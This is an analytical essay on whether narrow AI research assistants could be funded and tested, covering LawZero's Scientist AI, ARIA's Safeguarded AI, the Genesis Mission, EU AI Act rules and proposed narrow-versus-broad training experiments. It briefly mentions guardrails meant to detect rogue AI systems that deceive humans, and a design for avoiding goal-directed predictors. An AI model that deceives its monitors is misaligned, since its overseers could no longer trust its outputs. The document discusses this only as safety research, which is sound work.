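The most prominent attempt to fund an alternative to today's AI agents is LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It began in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff (Patriquin, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026).

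LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had promised it up to C$300 million in September 2026. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* put Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the money as secured, but "up to" means the final amount could be lower. Even the full amount is a little over US$200 million, less than half the computing cost of a leading model.

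LawZero wants to build "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what is true without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Software first rewrites the training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The model then learns to estimate how likely statements are, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by too much.

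Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among untrained predictors with similar errors, some share would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is simple if one assumes that C has a limit, so the safety case depends on both numbers being small in a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but give no measurements. They also describe what the rewriting software must do but don't provide a finished version.

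Scientist AI is meant to estimate the probability of any claim that people can put into words, so it is not a narrow system. LawZero's *Research* explains that the laboratory wants to limit a system's goals and means of acting while making it as intelligent as possible. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and also to fine-tune existing open models, a quicker method that would lose the mathematical guarantees. LawZero's published results so far are mostly theoretical, and its first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' models. The laboratory also expects the system to suggest hypotheses in fields such as medicine and AI safety, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). If Scientist AI works, it will show that a research assistant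 doesn't need goals of its own, but not that it can do without broad knowledge.

Fifteen months after LawZero's launch, two governments had promised it serious money, although its design was unproven and had no obvious commercial appeal. Bengio's standing as one of the best-known scientists in AI probably helped. Narrow assistants have no similar project, perhaps because nobody so well known has asked for the money rather than because governments would refuse.

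Bengio's explanation for the companies' lack of interest resembles the one that supporters of narrow AI give. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, doubted that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because companies would then be investing more in it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand the idea, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods. The first reason is plausible, because he had not yet published the mathematics. The second is harder to check, and an inventor might also give it if the companies had considered the idea and found it unconvincing.

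### ARIA: a project that general models overtook

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. An engineer might describe how a power grid behaves and what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way to control the grid, with a proof that it meets those requirements, and a simpler program would check the proof.

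ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a plan to give £18 million to one non-profit for the machine learning. Up to five teams received funding to work on proposals for three and a half months. The winner would have started in early 2026 and worked until the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*.

ARIA cancelled that part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November 2025, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon "by default". He based this on the progress of the last four or five leading models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites a later example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, work that would take a person an estimated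 2 to 17 weeks.

ARIA has moved its effort into mathematical tools and practical applications, and opened a call for cybersecurity projects in May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). The finished products may be narrow, such as a program that only balances a power grid, but ARIA expects general models to help build them.

ARIA had £18 million and two years, but decided that the industry would probably reach the same goal first without its help. This is evidence that subsidised AI projects can fall behind. It doesn't count as a failed attempt at a narrow research assistant, because ARIA never set out to build one.

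### The Genesis Mission: paying for both kinds

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into one platform. It will use the data to train scientific models, as well as agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order did not set a budget, but in December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million. The order also set a target of showing within 270 days that the platform could work on at least one scientific challenge.

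The mission could produce new specialised models, because the government owns large datasets that companies don't have. But it also relies on general models. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in December 2025 to work with the department. Google began offering its Gemini-based AI Co-Scientist to all 17 of the department's national laboratories. Scientists there will have a general assistant while they build specialised models, so the department has little reason to pay for a narrow one as well.

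### How European law treats a large model with one task

Rules could favour narrow AI even without a subsidy. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report accidents.

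The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exempt large but narrow models, such as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to turn speech into text. That is ten times the computing power that normally marks a general-purpose model, and the model produces language, but it is exempt because it can only transcribe. The extra duties for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not apply to a transcription model even above 10²⁵ FLOP.

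The guidelines favour research tools more clearly than research assistants, even narrow ones. A chemistry assistant reads papers, writes code, designs experiments and explains results. Regulators could easily decide that these are a wide range of tasks, even though they all serve chemistry. A separate exemption for AI made solely for scientific research could help, but it might not cover an assistant that companies also use for commercial work.

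The basic duties cost very little compared with a $500 million training run, so a developer is very unlikely to abandon a general model just to avoid writing documentation. The duties for systemic risk are a stronger incentive, but a developer can also avoid them by training a smaller general model.

### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed much stronger rules in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task but has little autonomy or generality, so it would face light rules. The rules would be stricter for systems with two of these properties and strictest for those with all three. Aguirre would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

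He would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, meaning they would pay even if they had been careful. In the earlier example, a laboratory prefers a general assistant at $15,000 a year to an equally good narrow one at $16,000. If the general assistant's developer had to pay for the extra $5,000 of expected harm to other people, its price would rise to about $20,000, and the laboratory would choose the narrow one. Unless the law also requires developers to buy insurance, liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

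But developers could avoid the strictest rules without making anything narrow. They would drop whichever of the three properties was easiest to give up, and for a research assistant that might well be autonomy. Scientist AI, for example, is meant to be general and intelligent but to have no goals. A company could also sell a general model that needs permission before every step. Aguirre might be satisfied with either, since he wants to prevent the dangerous combination. A government that specifically wanted narrow assistants would need a rule about generality alone.

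### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that governments should want specialised AI even if there were no danger of losing control of AI. They accept that too much specialisation is bad for people, who get bored and lose their sense of purpose, but point out that software doesn't have this problem.

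Their strongest arguments concern security. A general model needs data from all over the internet, which makes it harder to spot private information or text that an attacker has planted. A specialised component is easier to test, and engineers can give it only the access it needs. If an attacker takes over a program that predicts reactions and has no internet connection, the damage will be limited. Engineers can also say precisely what a specialised component should do, and sometimes prove that it does it. This helps less with a research assistant, because nobody can fully specify what a good hypothesis is. The assistant also needs to read papers from many sources.

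El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss a statistical argument for general models, based on a result called Stein's paradox. Estimating three or more unrelated quantities together from noisy data, by pulling each estimate slightly towards a common value, gives a smaller expected total error than estimating each one separately. They reply that this argument ignores the cost of computation and the risk of bad data. Another reply is that the guarantee covers only the total error. The error for one of the quantities can increase, so the result doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at chemistry if it is also trained on law and history.

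They complain that the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. This is partly true, because the Act puts its heaviest duties on certain uses, such as screening job applicants, and a specialised product may be designed for that use. But a company that uses a general model to screen applicants faces those duties too, so they exaggerate when they compare specialised models to an eye surgeon who has less freedom to operate than a family doctor.

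### Could a general model pass as a narrow one?

A subsidy for narrow AI needs a definition of "narrow", and companies will look for the cheapest way to meet it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask how to describe the use of a language model that translates posts on a social network. It could be social media, translation or next-word prediction, and the model seems more or less general depending on the answer. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do. By that definition, a general model offered only through a chemistry interface counts as specialised, so its developer could collect the subsidy by hiding most of the model's abilities.

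Something similar happened with the Orphan Drug Act. In 2017, Kaiser Health News found that more than 70 of about 450 drugs approved under the Act had first reached the market as treatments for common diseases. Those approvals were legal, and some gave patients a tested treatment, but Congress did not pass the Act to help drugs that were already profitable.

A funder could ask for proof that the abilities are missing. An independent team might get the model's weights and a fixed budget to retrain it on, say, virology or hacking, and the developer would be paid only if the team failed. Such a test can distinguish real removal from superficial removal, since models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted retraining far better than models with protections added afterwards. The test would have to cover a sample of subjects the developer didn't know in advance. Someone would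 also have to check the whole product, because a company could connect 20 narrow models and sell them as a general assistant.

### Too late, or out of reach

Even a truly narrow assistant would be of little use if general models had moved far ahead by the time it was ready. How far behind it could fall and still be useful depends on its job. Bengio says a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A guardrail two years behind might be worthless. A two-year-old yeast assistant could still make discoveries, but biologists with a better general assistant would have little reason to use it. A funder would then have to pay for regular retraining, or pay the biologists to use the weaker system.

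Rules restricting general models could reduce the gap, but only for the developers they cover. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both companies build general systems and get 2 points each. If a law took 2 points from the first company for doing so but didn't apply to the second, the first would switch to narrow systems, because 1 point is better than none. The second would keep building general systems and get 4 points instead of 2, because the first had switched.

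A large market can extend a law's reach. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell models there, and few would want to give up that many customers. But the Act can't stop a company from using a general model in its own laboratory elsewhere, and governments usually exempt their armed forces from such laws. A subsidy avoids these limits because it doesn't need to bind anyone, though it also leaves every general model in place.

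### What a subsidised project could prove

One successful project would refute the claim that narrow research AI is infeasible, at least in that project's field, regardless of who paid for it or whether it made money. Independent tests would have to confirm that the assistant was narrow and could do open-ended research. The project's accounts would also help to show whether narrow assistants are uncompetitive or developers merely lack incentives to build them. If the assistant cost about as much as a general one for the same research, a lack of incentives was probably the main obstacle.

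A failure would be much harder to interpret than a success. The project might have had too little money, a poor design or weak researchers, or it might have chosen an unusually difficult field. Even a well-run project could fail when narrow assistants are feasible. If it had a 40% chance of success in that case, its failure would raise the probability that they are infeasible from 50% to only 62.5%.

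How much a failure would reveal depends on the form of the subsidy. If a funder offers to buy narrow assistants and no company responds, that reveals little, because the price may have been too low. A grant at least pays for an attempt, and the funder can require the team to publish what it tried, what it spent and where the system fell short. Grants to several teams with different methods would make their failures more nearly independent.

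## Which tests would tell the explanations apart?

Smaller tests can help a funder learn whether a complete narrow assistant could work before paying to build one, as long as the three explanations predict different results.

| Possible observation | If infeasible | If uncompetitive | If unincentivized | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models lead today's benchmarks | expected | expected | expected | no |
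| Nobody sells a narrow research assistant | expected | expected | expected | hardly |
| Adapted specialists sell well | expected | expected | expected | no |
| With equal compute, a narrow model does research about as well as a broad one | no | no | yes | yes |
| A narrow model catches up only with several times the compute | no | yes | no | yes |
| Every narrow design stops improving before it becomes useful | yes | no | no | yes |
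| Narrow assistants appear in fields with large budgets | no | rarely | yes | yes, if they appear |
| Developers with a strong reason to shed breadth try to do so | research fails | research costs much more | research costs little more | yes |

Much of the evidence people cite in this debate belongs in the first three rows. A new record for a general model, for example, doesn't help anyone choose between the explanations.

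### A matched comparison

The most direct test is to train narrow and broad models with the same resources and compare their research. Chemistry would suit this test because it has a large literature and laboratories can check many predictions. The test needs four kinds of model.

| Model | Training data | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| General | an ordinary broad mixture, about 2% chemistry | What does a narrow model have to compete with? |
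| Chemistry-rich | 20% chemistry, 80% from all other fields | Does breadth help when the amount of chemistry is equal? |
| Narrow | 20% chemistry, 80% prerequisites | Is narrow data enough? |
| Cut-down | the general model's answers on chemistry and its prerequisites | Does the finished system have to be broad? |

The prerequisites would include plain English, mathematics, statistics, basic physics and enough programming to analyse data. Leaving them out would bias the test against the narrow model, since the parity networks that Michaud and colleagues trained never learned the composite task unless they were also trained on its simpler parts.

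The general, chemistry-rich and narrow models would each come in three sizes, with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model of the largest size would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, 100 times as much as the smallest. Training each version three times from different random weights would show how much of any difference is due to chance. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $500 million, these 27 runs would cost about $600,000 in computing, though a small team would probably pay more per calculation. The cut-down models would cost extra.

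Chemistry text might run short. The number of times a model reads each text is:

passes = chemistry's share × total training tokens / unique chemistry tokens

A model trained on 200 billion tokens, 20% of them chemistry, would make 16 passes over 2.5 billion unique tokens of chemistry. Earlier research found that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for only about four passes if the model trains on nothing else. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained language models more than 2,000 times and found that 15 to 20 passes can be best when a model also trains on plenty of new general text. The best number was lower for larger models, and the largest they trained had 805 million parameters, so 16 passes may be too many here. But the chemistry-rich model would repeat the same text equally often, so it is a fair comparison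 for the narrow one.

The narrow mixture should also get some tuning, because developers have spent years improving general mixtures. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) describes a way to predict the best mixture for a chosen field from a few small training runs.

After pretraining, every model would get the same practice at following instructions and doing research tasks, the same tools and the same computing time per question. The practice has to be varied. *SCOPE* (2026) trained a general model, Qwen3-8B, on four kinds of open-ended task (long answers, summaries, plans and creative or practical writing), then repeated the training with one kind left out at a time. Over three rounds, the lead of training on all four kinds over the best three-kind mix grew from 0.24 points to 1.55. Leaving out planning lowered the score on a research-planning benchmark by 2.9 points. A chemistry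 model should therefore also practise planning and writing, using chemistry tasks.

### Scoring the research

The research tasks should come from work that was unpublished when the training data ended. Models this small would probably fail at open-ended projects, and if they all score zero, the test is useless. Easier tasks could include predicting the result of an experiment, finding a flaw in a method or choosing between two study designs.

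Plans need human judges. When Bao and colleagues asked AI models to rate hypotheses, the models' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But scientists often disagree with one another too. In reviews from 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers who compared the same pair of papers preferred the same one only 61% of the time.

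This figure gives a rough idea of how many judges the test needs. Suppose one paper in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability q. Two reviewers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 61% if q is about 73%. Under the same assumptions, the majority of a five-person panel would be right about 88% of the time. Each plan should therefore go to several chemists, who shouldn't know which model wrote it.

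The team also has to check that the narrow and cut-down models are narrow, using the same kind of retraining test a funder could require before paying a subsidy.

### What a gap would mean

The next table contains invented scores for a general model and three possible narrow ones. One unit of compute is the amount the smallest models use.

| Compute | General | Narrow, gap closes | Narrow, gap constant | Narrow, gap widens |
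|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20 | 12 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 units | 30 | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| 100 units | 40 | 38 | 37 | 32 |
| Cost penalty at 10 units | | 220% | 100% | 220% |
| Cost penalty at 100 units | | 60% | 100% | 530% |

The penalty compares the compute that each model needs for the same score:

cost penalty = narrow model's compute / general model's compute − 1

In the constant case, for example, the narrow model scores 37 with 100 units of compute. The general model gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so it would reach 37 with about 50 units. The penalty is 100/50 − 1, or 100%.

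If the gap closes, a narrow assistant might cost only a little more than a general one at the scale of a leading model, and a lack of incentives would become the most likely explanation. If the gap stays constant, narrow training costs twice as much at every scale, which makes it uncompetitive, but a subsidy could cover the difference. If the gap widens, the subsidy has to grow with each generation of models, and eventually no funder could afford it.

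Even in the widening case, the narrow model is still improving. A narrow model whose scores level off well below what chemists find useful, say at 25, 26 and 26, would be better evidence that narrow AI cannot work. The cut-down model would have to fail too, because if it did as well as the general model, only the training would need to be broad.

The penalty covers only the computing cost of training. A developer would also have to compare the costs of data, staff and running the model.

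### The nearest results so far

Nobody is known to have run this comparison in full, but several teams have done something similar.

In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a small language model, with 124 million parameters, entirely on neuroscience, using 1.3 billion tokens from papers published between 2002 and 2022. The test used 200 summaries of studies from 2023, each paired with a copy in which neuroscientists had changed the result. The model picked the real summary 63% of the time, about as often as human experts (63.4%) and more often than guessing would (50%).

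Luo and colleagues also took a model of the same size, already trained on general web text, and fine-tuned it on the neuroscience papers. It scored 63.5%, one more correct answer out of 200. Broad pretraining made almost no difference at this size, even though the web text was about seven times as long as the neuroscience text. However, much larger general models scored about 15 points higher, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap came from size and how much from broader training.

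Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) ran the closest study of how specialisation changes with scale, *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on another 58.7 billion tokens. Some models were trained on one pass through a large collection of Portuguese web pages, and others on seven passes through only pages about law, medicine or accounting.

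The specialised models did better than the generally trained models on Brazilian professional exams in their own field at every size. As the models grew, this advantage stayed about the same in law and seemed to increase in medicine and accounting. The specialised models did worse on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so their advantage did not come simply from training on better pages.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues also report that specialisation became more efficient in larger models. With 1.5 billion parameters, the general model needed 1.6 times as much training to reach its best score on the legal exams as the legal model needed to reach its own. With 14 billion, it needed 4.3 times as much. These ratios don't measure how much more training the general model needs to reach the same score as the legal one, because the two models' best scores were different.

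Another possible, less encouraging explanation for the rising ratio is that the largest legal model stopped improving early because it needed more legal text than the team had. It reached its best score after 12.6 billion tokens, or one and a half passes through the legal pages, while the smallest legal model reached its best after 33.6 billion, or four passes. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models start to overfit sooner, which means they memorise repeated text and get worse at handling new text.

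All these models started from Qwen, which had broad training. The study is good evidence that a developer with a general model and a limited budget should concentrate on the field that matters, but it doesn't show that the developer could have done without the general model.

The experiments by Sedova and colleagues suggest one reason why broad data might help even if it teaches nothing about the field. They estimate the value of rereading a text with this formula, in which r is the number of passes and r₁ controls how quickly rereading loses its value:

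value in fresh passes = 1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

If r₁ were 10, for example, 16 passes would be worth about 8.8 passes through new text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11. General text has no such limit because there is always more of it, and reading it seems to stop the model from memorising the scarce text too soon. English text had this effect for models learning German, as did general web text for models learning mathematics. A narrow model's prerequisites might have the same effect, but Sedova and colleagues tested only general text.

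### Removing one field at a time

A second experiment would start with the broad mixture and remove unrelated fields, to find out which of them chemistry research depends on. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, and nine others on the same collection with one kind of text missing. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on 27 sets of questions. The table shows how some of the removals changed the scores.

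| Text removed | Share of the data | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| Legal documents | 9% | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Books | 7% | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| General web pages | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 |

Removing legal documents or books did not harm the biomedical scores, as one would expect if a narrow model can do without unrelated fields. But removing general web pages lowered the academic scores more than removing the academic papers did. The researchers suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that a model can still learn academic material from them.

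The tests measure answers to short questions rather than research ability. The team also trained each model only once, so the improvement on academic questions after removing academic papers may be partly luck. The parts of the training data differ in size, so the loss from removing web pages could come from having less text, less variety or both.

A better experiment would keep the total amount of text constant. But then, as *BiMix* (2024) points out, changing one field's share changes the shares of others. If chemistry text replaces law text, the extra chemistry could hide the damage from removing law. The team should therefore keep the amount of chemistry fixed and replace the law text with text from the other fields.

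Removing fields one at a time can also miss knowledge that several fields teach, such as statistics. After the single removals, the team should remove two fields together, then three, and so on, starting with those that mattered least. If the research suddenly gets worse when the team removes psychology, for example, psychology may be a prerequisite. If every removal makes the research a little worse, breadth itself is probably useful.

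The loss is easiest to interpret as wasted training. If a model trained on 150 billion tokens without law ends with the research score that the full mixture reached after 135 billion, removing law has wasted 10% of the training. Sedova and colleagues used a similar calculation to measure the loss from a badly chosen mixture.

The experiment can be fairly cheap. *Dolma* (2024) tested changes to its open collection of three trillion tokens on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and stopped each run at 150 billion tokens because finishing would have cost too much. At the price assumed above, one such run costs about $5,400. With ten unrelated fields, the experiment would need a baseline, ten versions that each remove one field, and nine that remove more than one. Running each three times would cost about $320,000.

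### What developers do under pressure

Some evidence will come without an experiment. A working narrow assistant in a rich field such as drug discovery would show that narrow research AI can work in at least some fields. The absence of one is much weaker evidence that it can't.

Developers who have a reason to give up breadth are more informative. A laboratory that runs an assistant day and night would save money with a smaller model, and one that handles secret data may need a model that fits on its own computers. Lama and colleagues give local use, control over data and reproducibility as reasons to choose specialised models with published weights. But a small general model with published weights offers the same benefits, so a laboratory can get them without choosing a specialised model.

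The best tests would be cases where breadth is expensive, for example because an insurer charges more for a model that could help with hacking. Suppose a company pays $50 million a year for safeguards around a general model when a narrow one would need none. If it removes the unwanted abilities and its research continues as before, narrow research AI is feasible in that field. If it keeps paying, it probably expects the added expense or worse research from a narrow model to outweigh the $50 million a year it would save. But it might never have considered a narrow model, so someone would have to ask the company.

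Developers may already have useful results. Sedova and colleagues ran their experiments at Apple, and companies that train large models presumably test many mixtures before choosing one. A funder could offer to pay to publish any tests that included a narrow mixture, especially those that failed.

### How a test could mislead

A model that looks narrow may have learned a lot from other fields, which makes narrow training look better than it is. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had software rate web pages from 0 to 5 for relevance. They accepted legal pages that scored above 3, but found so few good pages on medicine and accounting that they lowered the thresholds to 1.4 and 1.0. The accounting model must have been trained on plenty of text that had little to do with accounting. A narrow model can also gain knowledge from other fields later, if a general model writes the examples used to fine-tune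 it.

A weak starting model has the opposite effect, which is why Lama and colleagues want to repeat their astronomy comparison with stronger ones. Training every model from scratch with the same modern methods avoids this problem, but small technical choices can still put the narrow model at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues trained on neuroscience text alone, they got worse results with a standard tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, than with one made for neuroscience. The standard tokenizer broke up many technical terms that the neuroscience one kept whole. Each model should have a tokenizer suited to its data.

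Tasks that reward recall also favour narrow models, which are trained on more text about the field. Exam questions are one example, but even predicting new results may require less reasoning than it seems to. Luo and colleagues suggest that their small model succeeded by learning patterns in the neuroscience literature. The test should therefore include experiments whose results surprised specialists, since relying on familiar patterns would give the wrong answer.

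People can supply the breadth that a model lacks. A chemist who works with a narrow assistant may correct its statistics, notice that a plan breaks a safety rule and drop ideas that no journal would publish. The team should test each model alone and then with chemists who spend the same number of hours with each. If the narrow model does badly alone but well with a chemist, it could be a useful assistant but couldn't run a project by itself.

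Finally, a result may hold only for small models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text had a much greater effect on larger models, and other effects of narrow data could also grow with model size. Sedova and colleagues tried to predict the performance of their largest model from the smaller ones. Their formula explained 65% of the variation in the German results and 73% in mathematics. It explained 95% in German and 88% in mathematics when they predicted the second half of training from the first half at a single size.

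Training the largest leading models has taken more than 8,000 times as much compute as training a 10-billion-parameter model would take in this comparison. Before anyone relies on the trend, the team should publish a prediction for a 30-billion-parameter model and then train that model. The run would use about nine times as much compute as the largest of the other runs and cost roughly $540,000.
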